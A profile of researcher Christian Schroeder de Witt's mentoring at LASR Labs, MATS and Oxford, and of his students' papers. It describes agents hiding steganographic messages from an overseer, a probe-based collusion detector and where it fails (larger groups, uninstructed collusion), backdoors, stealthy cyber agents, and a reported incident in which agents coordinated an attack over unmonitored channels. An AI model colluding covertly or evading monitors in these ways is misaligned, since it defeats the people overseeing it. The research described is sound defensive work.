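# Christian Schroeder de Witt as a mentor: LASR Labs, MATS and student supervision at Oxford

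## What is LASR Labs, and what is Schroeder de Witt's documented part in it?

Christian Schroeder de Witt is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford. He leads the Oxford Witt Lab, a group in the Department of Engineering Science that studies the security of AI systems, especially interacting AI agents. His doctorate was in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The Foresight Institute, in its biography *Christian Schroeder de Witt*, credits him and Sam Sokota with a breakthrough on perfectly secure steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking data so that no observer can detect it.

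Schroeder de Witt supervises students at Oxford, mentors in MATS (a research training programme that pairs early-career researchers with AI safety mentors), and has a connection with LASR Labs. LASR (London AI Safety Research) Labs is a 13-week programme in which small supervised teams each write a paper on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI. The published evidence does not show that he supervised any of those teams.

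### Multi-agent security and collusion

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more such agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and affect one another through direct messages or by changing a shared environment. Multi-agent security is the study of these systems' security problems. He defines it to include threats that arise or grow through interaction, defences against them (including detection and governance), and trade-offs between security, performance and coordination. It also covers the design of safe protocols for communication between agents, and agents' interactions with human users and institutions.

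That is a wide definition, and it comes from the person who proposed the field. The argument for a separate field is that some dangers do not show up when an engineer examines one agent at a time. AI security researchers have mostly studied attacks on a single model, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). Traditional cybersecurity relies on rigid protocols and access controls, whereas agents built on language models can send each other any message in ordinary prose. Schroeder de Witt traces the field's name to a 2023 workshop at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference.

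Collusion connects his work with LASR's. Agents collude when they coordinate covertly to the disadvantage of others, whereas agents that openly divide up a task are cooperating. The opening illustration of his 2025 paper shows two malicious agents, Mallory and Trudy, who post on a message board that a human called Bob also uses. An overseer reads the board and sees nothing wrong, but both agents have hidden backdoors that let them pass secret messages inside their innocent-looking posts and agree on how to deceive Bob.

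### How a LASR round works

A LASR Labs round starts with an open call. Applicants for summer 2024 filled in a form, sat a technical test and then had an interview, according to *Apply to LASR Labs* (2024). Riggs, Robertson and LASR Labs (2025), in *LASR Labs*, described a similar process with a skills assessment and an interview. LASR looks for experience in machine learning engineering and strong quantitative skills, but it sets no fixed requirement for experience. Past participants have included undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in physics or chemistry who had never worked on AI safety.

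Applicants do not apply to a particular supervisor and may not know who the supervisors will be. LASR published the call for its January to April 2026 round on 12 September 2025, with a deadline of 10 October, and said only that it would announce the supervisors in the next couple of months.

Participants spend the first week, which LASR now calls week 0, choosing a problem. They study and criticise a set of proposed projects (about twelve in 2024), asking how each would reduce a risk from advanced AI. LASR spends a week on this because it thinks that judging which projects are promising usually takes years to learn, and that a well-executed paper on a question of little importance does not help much. At the end of the week, participants state their preferences and LASR sorts them into teams of three or four. In the 2023 round, everyone got one of their top-rated projects.

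Participants then do twelve weeks of full-time, in-person research at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that LASR shares with organisations such as Apollo Research. Each team must write and submit a paper, which can be a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper. An experienced researcher supervises each team and works with it on the paper. LASR's own staff run workshops on writing and engineering, bring in speakers, coach participants on careers and keep the teams to their schedule. In 2024 all of this support was optional except the schedule management.

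A LASR supervisor has a fairly definite job. In 2024 LASR invited researchers to put themselves forward through a form, then narrowed down the supervisors and projects together. It aimed to finalise the mentors by 24 May, a week before it sent offers to participants, so the supervisor's project was in place before the team existed.

### From unpaid summer projects to a paid programme

LASR Labs was previously called AI Safety Hub Labs. In summer 2023, the programme ran for 12 weeks, part-time or full-time, with groups of up to five people. It was unpaid because the organisers lacked funds. It aimed to get people started on AI safety research, with a preprint as the goal.

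LASR Labs may have an earlier origin in Oxford. In *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, the group's founders describe supervised research projects that they also called "Labs", and they give a contact address at AI Safety Hub. They do not say that one programme grew out of the other, though it seems likely. Schroeder de Witt does not appear in their account, so an Oxford origin would not be evidence of his involvement.

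By the summer of 2024 the programme had its present name and had become full-time. It still lasted 12 weeks, with one week for choosing projects and eleven for research. Participants got their travel expenses and free lunch and dinner on weekdays, but the call for applications did not offer a stipend. For the next round, Robertson (2024), in *LASR Labs: Apply by Oct 27th*, advertised a 13-week programme that paid £11,000 and gave teams twelve weeks after they chose their projects.

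LASR's stipend stayed at £11,000, or about £850 a week, for all four rounds in 2025 and 2026. LASR has raised it to £15,000, or about £1,150 a week, for the round that starts in January 2027, with food, office space and flights provided in addition.

Part of the money has come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It recommended £37,359 to AI Safety Hub for its Labs, to match students with mentors. After the name change, it recommended £230,010 for what Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* describes as help for people moving into full-time AI safety careers. Neither grant notice has a date, so it is not certain that the larger grant paid for the first stipends. It would cover about twenty of them at £11,000 each, with very little left over.

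### The supervisor lists

LASR usually names the supervisors of the current round in its call for the next one. The resulting public record is haphazard and has gaps.

| Round | Supervisors named in LASR's calls and project summaries |
|---|---|
| Summer 2023, as AI Safety Hub Labs | Francis Rhys Ward, Lewis Hammond, Nandi Schoots, Joar Skalse, Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea |
| Summer 2024 | No names in the calls |
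| Spring 2025 | No names in the calls |
| Summer 2025 | Joseph Bloom, Jacob Pfau, Mary Phuong, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Charlie Griffin, David Lindner |
| Winter 2026 | Kola Ayonrinde, Noah Siegel, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Stefan Heimersheim, David Africa, Robert Kirk |
| Summer 2026, pooled with winter 2026 | David Africa, Felix Hofstätter, Callum McDougall, Stefan Heimersheim, Magda Dubois, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Bartosz Cywinski, Andrew Draganov, Satvik Golechha |

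Schroeder de Witt is on none of these lists. For 2023, summer 2025 and winter 2026, this is good evidence that he was not a supervisor, because the 2023 list gives one supervisor for each of five projects and the other two lists appear complete. The last row is weaker evidence. It comes from the call for winter 2027, which names a selection of supervisors from two cohorts. It omits three people who supervised in winter 2026 (Ayonrinde, Siegel and Kirk), so it could also omit someone who supervised in summer 2026. The supervisors for winter 2027 had not yet been listed when applications opened.

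One team in the 2023 LASR round worked on Schroeder de Witt's subject. It formally defined collusion between learning agents in partially observable stochastic games, which model several players acting over time when each sees only part of the situation and chance affects what happens next. The team then asked how a designer could change such a game to make collusion less likely, and proposed three mechanisms that provably reduce collusion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Experiments with simple learning agents supported the theory. The paper went to the multi-agent security workshop at NeurIPS 2023, to which Schroeder de Witt traces his field. Lewis Hammond supervised the project, so the topic of a LASR project is not enough to show that Schroeder de Witt supervised it.

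Schroeder de Witt co-authored a 2024 paper on collusion with a LASR team. LASR ran one round that year, in the summer, but its calls for applications do not name that round's supervisors. *Apply to LASR Labs* was published before LASR had chosen them. *LASR Labs Summer 2025 applications are open* (2025) lists the titles of the five papers and posts from summer 2024, including one on collusion, but no authors or supervisors. In autumn 2024, LASR described its supervisors up to then only by employer: Apollo Research, Decode Research and top UK universities. That description fits a researcher at Oxford, but also many other people.

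The lists therefore don't cover 2024, the year that matters most for him. LASR changes most of its supervisors from one round to the next, so his absence from the rounds of 2023, summer 2025 and winter 2026 is not evidence either way about whether he supervised in 2024. A list of the summer 2024 supervisors would settle the question.

Collusion also seems to have faded from LASR's programme afterwards. In 2024 LASR still listed multi-agent systems and collusion among the areas earlier participants had worked in. Riggs and colleagues report that by the summer of 2025 most projects dealt with methods for monitoring and controlling AI systems. LASR's topics for 2026 include interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and whether models can tell that they are being tested. These are examples rather than full lists, but a specialist in interacting agents would have had a more obvious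 place in LASR's early rounds than in its recent ones.

### Co-author, adviser, supervisor

This report does not count the 2024 co-authorship as supervision, because a supervisor holds a post that LASR fills and a co-author need not.

A LASR supervisor brings or takes on a project, is accepted by LASR before the round begins, and then guides one team until it submits. LASR can confirm who held the post. An adviser has a looser role, which might include commenting on a draft, suggesting earlier work or discussing a failed experiment, and a programme need not record any of it. Advisers sometimes become authors or are thanked in the paper. A co-author is someone whose contribution the team thought large enough for a place on the paper, whether it was an idea, a proof, some code, a good deal of writing, or supervision.

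The public record supports describing Schroeder de Witt's part in LASR as that of a co-author. Most supervisors in machine learning are listed as authors on the papers they supervise, but many listed authors never supervised anyone on the project, and an author list does not record who met the team each week.

Other programmes have described his role more explicitly. MATS presents him as one of its mentors on its page *Christian Schroeder de Witt*, and Oxford's Intelligent Earth programme labels him "Supervisor" on a page with the same title. LASR published nothing similar for 2024, so his role there that year is open to dispute.

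Neither the University of Oxford's profile, *Christian Schroeder de Witt*, nor the page of the same title from Schmidt Sciences, which made him an early career fellow in 2025, mentions LASR. Such biographies mostly cover posts, prizes and grants, and can easily leave out a summer project with a team of three or four, so the omission does not mean he had no part in LASR. Both pages also omit MATS, where he certainly mentored.

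## How does he mentor in MATS and at Oxford?

Schroeder de Witt has published little about how he mentors in MATS or at Oxford. Most public information covers the two institutions' rules, and the rest comes from a few lines by him and the people he has mentored.

### His entry in the Cooperative AI stream

MATS sorts its mentors into streams, each with its own research agenda. In May 2024 Schroeder de Witt, then a postdoctoral researcher in Oxford's Torr Vision Group, was one of two mentors in a stream on cooperative AI. According to MATS's *Cooperative AI*, the stream's research examined whether game theory could give a solid basis for reasoning about how advanced AI systems interact with each other and with people, and so help prevent catastrophic conflict.

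He introduced himself to applicants as a multi-agent learning researcher who now worked on AI safety and multi-agent security. Under AI safety he listed manipulation, deception and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Under multi-agent security he listed collusion and illusory attacks, in which an attacker feeds an agent false observations that the agent cannot easily tell from real ones. His other interests were information theory, security, reinforcement learning and agent-based modelling, which simulates many individual actors to study how they behave together.

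The other mentor in the stream, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, was much more specific. He described two topics he most wanted to supervise and asked for enough mathematics and game theory to follow his work. He offered weekly meetings of 30 to 60 minutes and comments on the substance of drafts, and said he would otherwise be mostly hands-off.

Schroeder de Witt wrote that he was looking for "passionate, autonomous, and kind scholars" (MATS now calls them fellows). He gave no technical requirements or meeting schedule. The request for autonomy suggests that he expected mentees to run their projects without daily direction, though he did not say so.

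He also named four of his students and mentees: Linas Nasvytis, a former master's student in statistics; Yat Long Lo, a former master's student in computer science; Khaulat Abdulhakeem, a mentee; and Eshaan Agrawal, a mentee and collaborator. He did not connect any of them with MATS, so they are better read as examples of people he had already guided than as MATS fellows.

### The fellows

There is public evidence that he mentored in two MATS cohorts, summer 2024 and winter 2026.

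The summer 2024 fellow was Anish Mudide, a computer science undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MATS's *Anish Mudide* names Schroeder de Witt as his mentor. That cohort had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, and its research phase lasted ten weeks in Berkeley, California. Mudide worked on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. This topic differed quite a bit from the interests in the stream entry, which suggests that Schroeder de Witt gave fellows a good deal of freedom in choosing their subject. However, Mudide also had an adviser at MIT, Max Tegmark, who co-authored the resulting paper, so the idea may not have come from the MATS mentoring.

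William L. Anderson joined MATS in winter 2026. In December 2025, the month he graduated from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, he wrote in *William L. Anderson* that he would start in Schroeder de Witt's "Multiagent Security stream" in January. By then the stream's name matched Schroeder de Witt's field. Anderson already had plenty of experience in AI safety, which MATS does not require. He had spent the previous summer working on security in multi-agent systems, with advice from Lewis Hammond, who had supervised LASR's collusion project in 2023.

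Ben Hagag of Carnegie Mellon University was probably a fellow in the same stream. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) lists MATS and the Oxford Witt Lab as affiliations for both men, and Schroeder de Witt is a co-author. In a post about the paper, Hagag and colleagues say they did the work during MATS Winter 2026, but they don't say who mentored Hagag. He too had academic support from his own university. Another co-author works at Carnegie Mellon, and the team says a course there helped shape how they framed the work.

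Of these three, only Anderson has commented publicly on Schroeder de Witt as a mentor. On his website he thanks Schroeder de Witt and three other people for their "mentorship and kindness". This is evidence of a good relationship, but the thanks were already on the site in December 2025, before the fellowship began, so they can't be a judgement on how the MATS stream went.

Mudide's cohort worked in Berkeley, and Anderson wrote during his fellowship that he was enjoying the Bay Area. Schroeder de Witt's post was in Oxford, so he probably mentored them at least partly by video call and message. MATS also has a London office, which fellows typically choose if they want to be near their mentor or prefer to work in the UK.

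### What MATS asks of mentors and fellows

Applicants to MATS first apply to broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy. Those who get through can then apply to as many individual streams within those tracks as they like. MATS's *Winter 2026* compares this step to applying to doctoral supervisors. Anyone who will be 18 by the start date can apply. MATS may contact referees, and some streams add interviews, coding tests or writing samples.

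The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows normally work 40 hours a week and can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. That adds up to at least 10 to 12 hours with the mentor for 400 to 480 hours of research. Many mentors no doubt give more, but a fellow who needs close direction would struggle on the minimum, so it makes sense that Schroeder de Witt asks for autonomous people.

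MATS fills part of the gap with research managers, staff who meet most fellows and mentors every week. The managers track progress, help with obstacles and coordinate projects. Hagag and Anderson's team thanked one of them, Srija Chakraborty, in their paper. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

These rules may not exactly match the ones Anderson saw when he applied. MATS has evidently revised its Winter 2026 page since then, because the page includes a biosecurity track that, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, first ran in autumn 2026.

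MATS says that fellows and mentors develop research directions together, and that fellows become more independent as the programme goes on. Each stream has its own method. MATS's *Summer 2026* includes a cybersecurity stream in which mentors assign the direction and fellows choose the tactics. A mentor in AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, proposes several projects but also accepts pitches. In a large shared stream, dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows get about a week to try some before stating their preferences. Schroeder de Witt has not published his own method. Hagag and Anderson's project was squarely within his agenda, unlike Mudide's, so he may have steered the 2026 fellows more firmly or attracted people who already shared his interests.

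Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied. Anderson may have received one. In May 2026, the *Research* page of his site still listed him as a fellow in the stream, several weeks after a 12-week programme starting in January would have ended, though he might just not have updated the page.

For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS (2026) offers fellows $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects.

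### Student projects at the Oxford Witt Lab

At Oxford, Schroeder de Witt mostly supervises people working towards a degree. The Oxford Witt Lab takes on later-year undergraduates, master's students and doctoral students, and he also invites visiting students to get in touch. The lab belongs to Engineering Science, but the Department of Computer Science also advertises the lab's projects to students on its MSc in Advanced Computer Science and to its third- and fourth-year undergraduates (Parts B and C).

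Students can take up one of the lab's suggested directions or propose their own, either within the lab's themes or in a new direction. They start by emailing a CV and a short description of their background and research interests. The lab warns that it gets too many requests to answer them all.

It offers four themes:

- Strategic cyber agents: students build and test AI systems that can attack or defend computer networks over long periods, including by moving slowly enough to escape notice.
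- Undetectable threats: students study attacks that a monitor may be unable to see, such as hidden messages between agents and secret backdoors in neural networks, and develop tools for detecting them.
- Foundations of interpretability: students try to establish what researchers can and cannot learn from a model's internal workings, and how to get around those limits.
- Multi-agent evaluation science: students develop ways to measure the abilities, robustness and security of groups of agents, and ask whether results from simulations hold in the outside world.

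Each theme comes with a short reading list, mostly of the lab's own work. Schroeder de Witt wrote or co-wrote at least 14 of the 17 entries, counting repeats. The lists also include papers by Nasvytis and Mudide, so a new student starts partly from earlier students' and fellows' work. Someone with an unrelated idea can still propose it, but would have less to build on.

The lab promises "regular, close supervision" and designs its projects to lead to publications. Only the lab describes its supervision this way, and it does not say how often students meet their supervisor. Two of his doctoral students have published short biographies, which name their supervisors and research topics but don't describe the supervision. In Foresight Institute's *Chandler Smith*, Smith names Philip Torr and Schroeder de Witt as his advisers and lists his subjects as multi-agent security, cooperative AI, AI control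 and the evaluation of agents. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, Julia Karbing names the same two supervisors and describes herself as a first-year student working on multi-agent security and deception.

Both students therefore have a second supervisor, and other members of the lab may help too. A job board's copy of the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security* (2026) lists support for student supervision as part of the job. The lab could therefore supervise students closely without Schroeder de Witt doing all of it himself.

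### Tutorials and doctoral classes

Besides guiding research, Schroeder de Witt has taught courses. He writes on his University of Oxford profile that he gave tutorials (small-group classes) as a Stipendiary Lecturer in Computer Science at St Catherine's College. He taught machine learning and core topics in computer science to students from several colleges. He reports consistently very positive feedback but does not publish any of it.

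He also taught in Oxford's AIMS centre (Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems), which trains doctoral students in cohorts. He developed advanced material on AI and combined theory with interactive exercises. He does not give dates or class sizes. His tutorials and classes may have led some students to ask him for a project, but he does not say so.

### LASR, MATS and Oxford compared

The table sets his two documented settings for research mentoring beside LASR.

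| | LASR Labs | MATS | Oxford Witt Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 13 weeks | 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | Depends on the degree, from a student project to a doctorate of several years |
| Selection | LASR chooses participants, who may not know the supervisors when they apply | Applicants apply to tracks and then to particular streams | Students email the lab, usually while on a degree course |
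| Choice of question | Participants rank a set of proposed projects | Fellows and mentors settle it together, by a method that varies between streams | Students take a suggested direction or propose their own |
| Who manages the work | A supervisor guides a team of three or four, and LASR staff keep the schedule | Fellows run the project with a weekly mentor meeting and help from a research manager | Schroeder de Witt supervises, in some cases with a co-supervisor, and postdoctoral researchers may help |

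Applicants to MATS and the Oxford Witt Lab can seek him out, so a mentor's reputation and published interests matter more there than at LASR. His 2024 MATS entry was brief and gave applicants little information. Prospective students can learn far more from the lab's four themes.

The largest practical difference is probably time. A MATS fellow has to find a question that can produce a result in about three months, while a doctoral student can recover from a failed first year. MATS and LASR also employ people to keep projects moving, while at Oxford more of that work falls to the student and the supervisors.

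His MATS stream and his lab overlap, however. Anderson called himself a MATS fellow "with the Oxford Witt Lab", and he and Hagag both put the lab's name on their paper. Smith was a MATS scholar before he began his doctorate at Oxford, though he does not say who mentored him at MATS.

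## What have his students and mentees produced?

Schroeder de Witt's students and mentees have written papers on detecting collusion between AI agents, training language models to work as a team, and recognising when a trained agent has met unfamiliar conditions. Most of their work aims to make AI safer, but one of the main papers aims to make models better at reasoning.

### His role in the papers

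The Oxford Witt Lab's reading lists include outside research and his own earlier papers, so they aren't a record of student work. The affiliations and author notes in each paper are better evidence of what his students produced.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen et al., 2026) names Schroeder de Witt as project supervisor. The joint first authors, Aaron Rose and Carissa Cullen, are both at Oxford, and Cullen's listed address is in Engineering Science, the lab's department. They don't say whether they are students. Schroeder de Witt's listed affiliation is "Witt Lab, University College London", so he may have moved there or taken a second post.

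*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink et al., 2024) credits Schroeder de Witt and Tim Franzmeyer with equal supervision. Linas Nasvytis had been Schroeder de Witt's master's student, so the paper is the clearest case of supervised student work.

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists Schroeder de Witt as last author, a position that often goes to the senior researcher, and as one of two contacts. This suggests he helped lead the project, though not necessarily as its supervisor. Chandler Smith, now one of Schroeder de Witt's doctoral students, gave the Cooperative AI Foundation as his affiliation on the paper.

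### Detecting collusion from inside the models

A company that runs several AI agents can read the messages they send each other, but colluding agents may keep their plans out of those messages. Rose and colleagues asked whether a monitor could detect collusion from the agents' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

Their detection framework, HELIOS, works in four steps:

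1. The monitor records each agent's activations at the end of its public message, from a layer near the middle of the model.
2. The researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, on agents that they know to be colluding or honest. The probe finds the direction in the activations that best separates the two groups.
3. The monitor measures how far a new agent's activations lie along that direction. This gives the agent a deception score, s = z · d, where z is the agent's activations and d is the direction.
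4. The monitor combines the agents' scores into one number for the whole group and reports collusion if the number passes a threshold.

The last step is difficult because the monitor isn't told which agents might be colluding. Rose and colleagues tried five methods. One, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score in the group. Another, Deception Split, is designed for two colluders among four agents and subtracts the average of the bottom two scores from the average of the top two.

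Suppose four agents score 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Peak Suspicion gives 2.1, and Deception Split gives 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7. If all four scored about 2, Peak Suspicion would hardly change, but Deception Split would fall to nearly zero.

The Asymmetry Probe combines several features of the scores, such as their average and spread. Sorted Concatenation ranks the agents by score and feeds their full activations to a second classifier. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores.

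Rose and colleagues prove that Deception Split is equivalent to the standard generalised likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the best-fitting collusion and innocent explanations account for the scores. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is S²/(2σ²), where S is the Deception Split and σ² is the variance of the scores, so a larger split is always stronger evidence of collusion. The proof assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed, but they accept that independence generally won't hold. They know of no test that is best for every group size and strength of signal, so they compared the five methods by experiment.

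#### The test scenarios

They built a benchmark called NARCBench, which has three parts:

- **Core** has 50 committee decisions in 17 fields. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients should get a liver. Two of the four agents have secret instructions to push for a particular option, and they plan together in a private channel before the public discussion.
- **Transfer** has six other kinds of group work: code review, software deployment, stock analysis, editing a knowledge base, writing a research report and covering a news story. In the code review, for example, one agent submits code with a security flaw and its partner writes a review that mentions only cosmetic problems.
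- **Stego** has 20 sessions of blackjack. One player keeps track of the cards and secretly signals to a partner, through ordinary table talk, when to bet more.

The researchers ran every scenario with and without collusion. They trained the probes only on Core, so Transfer and Stego test whether the detector works in new settings. They discarded 14 of the 50 Core collusion runs because at least one of the two agents had not voted as instructed or the pair had shown no sign of coordinating.

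#### How well it worked

Rose and colleagues report their results as AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen collusion run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They tested four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. At least one method scored 1.00 on Core for every model.

| Model | Transfer, best method | Transfer, average of five methods | Stego, best method | Stego, average of five methods |
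|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The "best method" columns overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because a user would have to choose a method before knowing which one worked. For GPT-OSS on the blackjack games, for example, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 and Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. GPT-OSS's Transfer scores cover only three of the six kinds of work, because it produced no usable collusion in the others.

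A detector with a high AUROC can also miss much of the collusion when false alarms must be rare. When the researchers allowed false alarms in only 1% of honest runs, the best method for Llama detected 38% of the collusion in Transfer. In the blackjack games, Activation Alignment detected all the collusion.

Reading the transcripts worked less well on blackjack. Qwen3, acting as a judge, caught 1 of the 20 collusion runs. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, flagged every run, including the honest ones. After the researchers gave it examples of card counting, it caught all 20 with no false alarms. With examples from Core instead, which is a fairer comparison with the probes, it caught 11. The probes are most useful when the form of collusion isn't known in advance.

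#### Collusion without instructions

The main weakness of these results is that the researchers told the agents to collude. A colluder's private instructions differ from an honest agent's, so the probe may partly detect those instructions rather than collusion. As a check, the researchers trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed. This suggests that the original probe was not picking up a general quirk of the data. But neither half had been told to collude, so the check doesn't rule out that the original probe partly detects the instructions.

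Rose and colleagues therefore tried their detector on collusion that arose without instructions. They used a setting by Shi and colleagues in which two agents approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault stops them from sending enough information to check it properly. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds in which at least one agent colluded. Only 2 of those 229 contained any stated reasoning about collusion, so a transcript monitor would have had little evidence to use.

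The probes did not do well either. Sorted Concatenation scored 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three scored about 0.5. It isn't clear how much of this was due to flaws in the probes, because the researchers could not tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or just judged the work badly.

The researchers also imitated part of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face through unmonitored channels. Scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but they mean very little because only 4 agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution on a shared message board, which was the behavior the researchers were looking for.

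Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents, the best method scored only 0.64 on Transfer, although blackjack scores stayed close to 1. The detector's scores fell less when the researchers told the agents that they were being evaluated. The Deception Split score, for instance, fell from 0.89 to 0.82 on average across the new settings.

HELIOS requires access to every agent's activations, so a company could use it on models it runs itself but not on agents that belong to someone else. The method is promising for catching instructed collusion within one company's system, but it is still unproven for collusion that agents arrive at by themselves.

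### MALT: training models as a team

MALT stands for Multi-Agent LLM Training. Motwani and colleagues wanted to know whether language models would reason better if each one trained for a different job. They used three copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B:

- The generator writes a first answer to a question.
- The verifier looks for mistakes in that answer.
- The refiner uses the answer and the critique to write a final answer.

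The final answer is easy to check for questions with known answers, but it is harder to work out which model made it right or wrong. A good critique can be followed by a wrong final answer, and a wrong first answer can still lead to a right one.

MALT deals with this by trying many combinations. For each training question, the generator writes three answers, the verifier writes three critiques of each answer, and the refiner writes three final answers for each critique, for a total of 27 final answers. A critique's value is the share of its final answers that are correct, and a first answer's value is the average value of its critiques. MALT labels anything above 0.5 as good and the rest as bad.

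Here is a made-up example for one first answer:

| Critique | Correct final answers | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | Good |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | Good |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | Bad |

The first answer's value is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.33) / 3 = 0.67, so it gets a good label even if it was wrong. The verifier learns to prefer critiques A and B to critique C. The refiner learns from comparing right and wrong final answers under B and C, but has no such comparison under A, where every final answer was right.

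With only three samples, some labels will be wrong. If the three final answers were independent, a critique that leads to a correct answer 40% of the time would still get a good label about 35% of the time. The method averages over thousands of examples, which should reduce the harm from these errors.

All three models then train on the good examples. The verifier and refiner also train on pairs of good and bad examples, using direct preference optimisation. The generator skips this step because it did not help. To answer a new question, the models run the whole process three times and take a majority vote.

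#### Results

Motwani and colleagues tested MALT on competition mathematics (MATH), common-sense questions (CSQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | MATH | CSQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 49.50 | 74.50 | 84.25 |
| Untrained team with voting | 53.50 | 79.00 | 87.00 |
| MALT without voting | 52.25 | 77.50 | 83.50 |
| MALT with voting | 57.25 | 81.50 | 90.50 |

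MALT scored 6 to 8 percentage points higher than a single model, but part of that gain comes from using a team of models and voting rather than from training. It scored 2.5 to 3.75 points higher than an untrained team that also votes. These are averages of four runs on random subsets of the test questions, and scores varied by about 1.5 to 4 points between runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain. Without voting, MALT did slightly worse than a single untrained model on GSM8K.

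There is better evidence that each role matters. On MATH, the score fell from 57.25 to 54.75 without the verifier and to 55.75 without the refiner. On a harder version of GSM8K that it had not trained on, MALT scored 84.75, against 71.75 for the untrained 8B model and 88.25 for a version of Llama almost nine times the size.

The researchers could not afford to test much larger models, so these results don't show how much MALT would help a leading model. The method also needs training questions whose answers a computer can check, and many real tasks don't have such answers.

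Motwani and colleagues argue that MALT could help with safety, either by making a team of small, trusted models good enough to oversee a more powerful model or by training a verifier to spot unsafe behaviour. They tested neither idea. All their experiments measured reasoning ability, so MALT is capability research with a possible safety use.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Nasvytis and colleagues studied agents trained by reinforcement learning rather than built on language models. These agents can fail badly in conditions absent from their training. Detecting these conditions could trigger a safe response, such as pulling a self-driving car over.

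By 2024, researchers usually tested these detectors by adding random noise to what the agent observed, or by making a fixed change to the environment, such as stronger gravity. Nasvytis and colleagues argued that many real faults behave differently. For example, a smudge on a camera distorts successive images in a similar way.

They imitated such faults with noise that depends on its own past. In the simplest case, the noise at time t is

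Y(t) = φY(t − 1) + ε(t),

where ε(t) is fresh random noise and φ controls how much of the previous step carries over. If φ is 0, each step is independent. If φ is 0.95, a disturbance fades slowly. In some tests they added this noise to what the agent observed, as a faulty sensor would. In others they added it to the state of the environment, which changes how the environment responds to the agent.

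The leading detectors predicted what would happen next and raised an alarm if the prediction was far off. They can miss persistent noise, because it may change each step only a little. The new detector, DEXTER, analyzes a stretch of observations together. It calculates many statistics, such as the number of peaks and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. Isolation forests, which are algorithms for finding unusual data points, then score how abnormal those statistics are.

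A second version, DEXTER+C, adds up evidence over time, so many slightly suspicious readings can together trigger an alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues report that the existing detectors failed on the new tests, that DEXTER reliably identified the anomalies, and that DEXTER+C did so in fewer steps.

That comparison was with the detectors of 2024, and newer work has followed. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues addressed the same problem in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025). *DEEDEE* (2025) introduced a detector designed to be fast and scalable, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) offers a common framework for testing such detectors. All three cite the work by Nasvytis and colleagues, which shows that other researchers noticed it but doesn't show that they adopted DEXTER.

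The idea of adding up evidence also appears in the lab's newer work. Rose and colleagues cite Nasvytis's paper among the methods that could extend their collusion detector to long conversations. They set out the mathematics but left testing for later.

### Safety, capability and other work

The collusion detector and DEXTER are both safety research, since each warns people that something may be going wrong. Only the collusion detector is about multiple agents; DEXTER monitors one agent and its environment.

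Anish Mudide's paper from his MATS fellowship, *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, concerns a more efficient form of sparse autoencoder. This work is not about multiple agents either, and the Oxford Witt Lab lists it under interpretability, with Schroeder de Witt as last author. It is best counted as safety research because understanding a model's internal workings gives people a better chance of noticing a problem, although it could also help developers improve the model.

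*REAL*, like MALT, is capability work. It is a benchmark that measures how well agents carry out tasks on simulated copies of real websites. Sumeet Motwani, the first author of MALT, is the last author of *REAL*, and Schroeder de Witt is a co-author. The lab has also published research with students and other collaborators on hidden communication between AI agents and on backdoors in neural networks.

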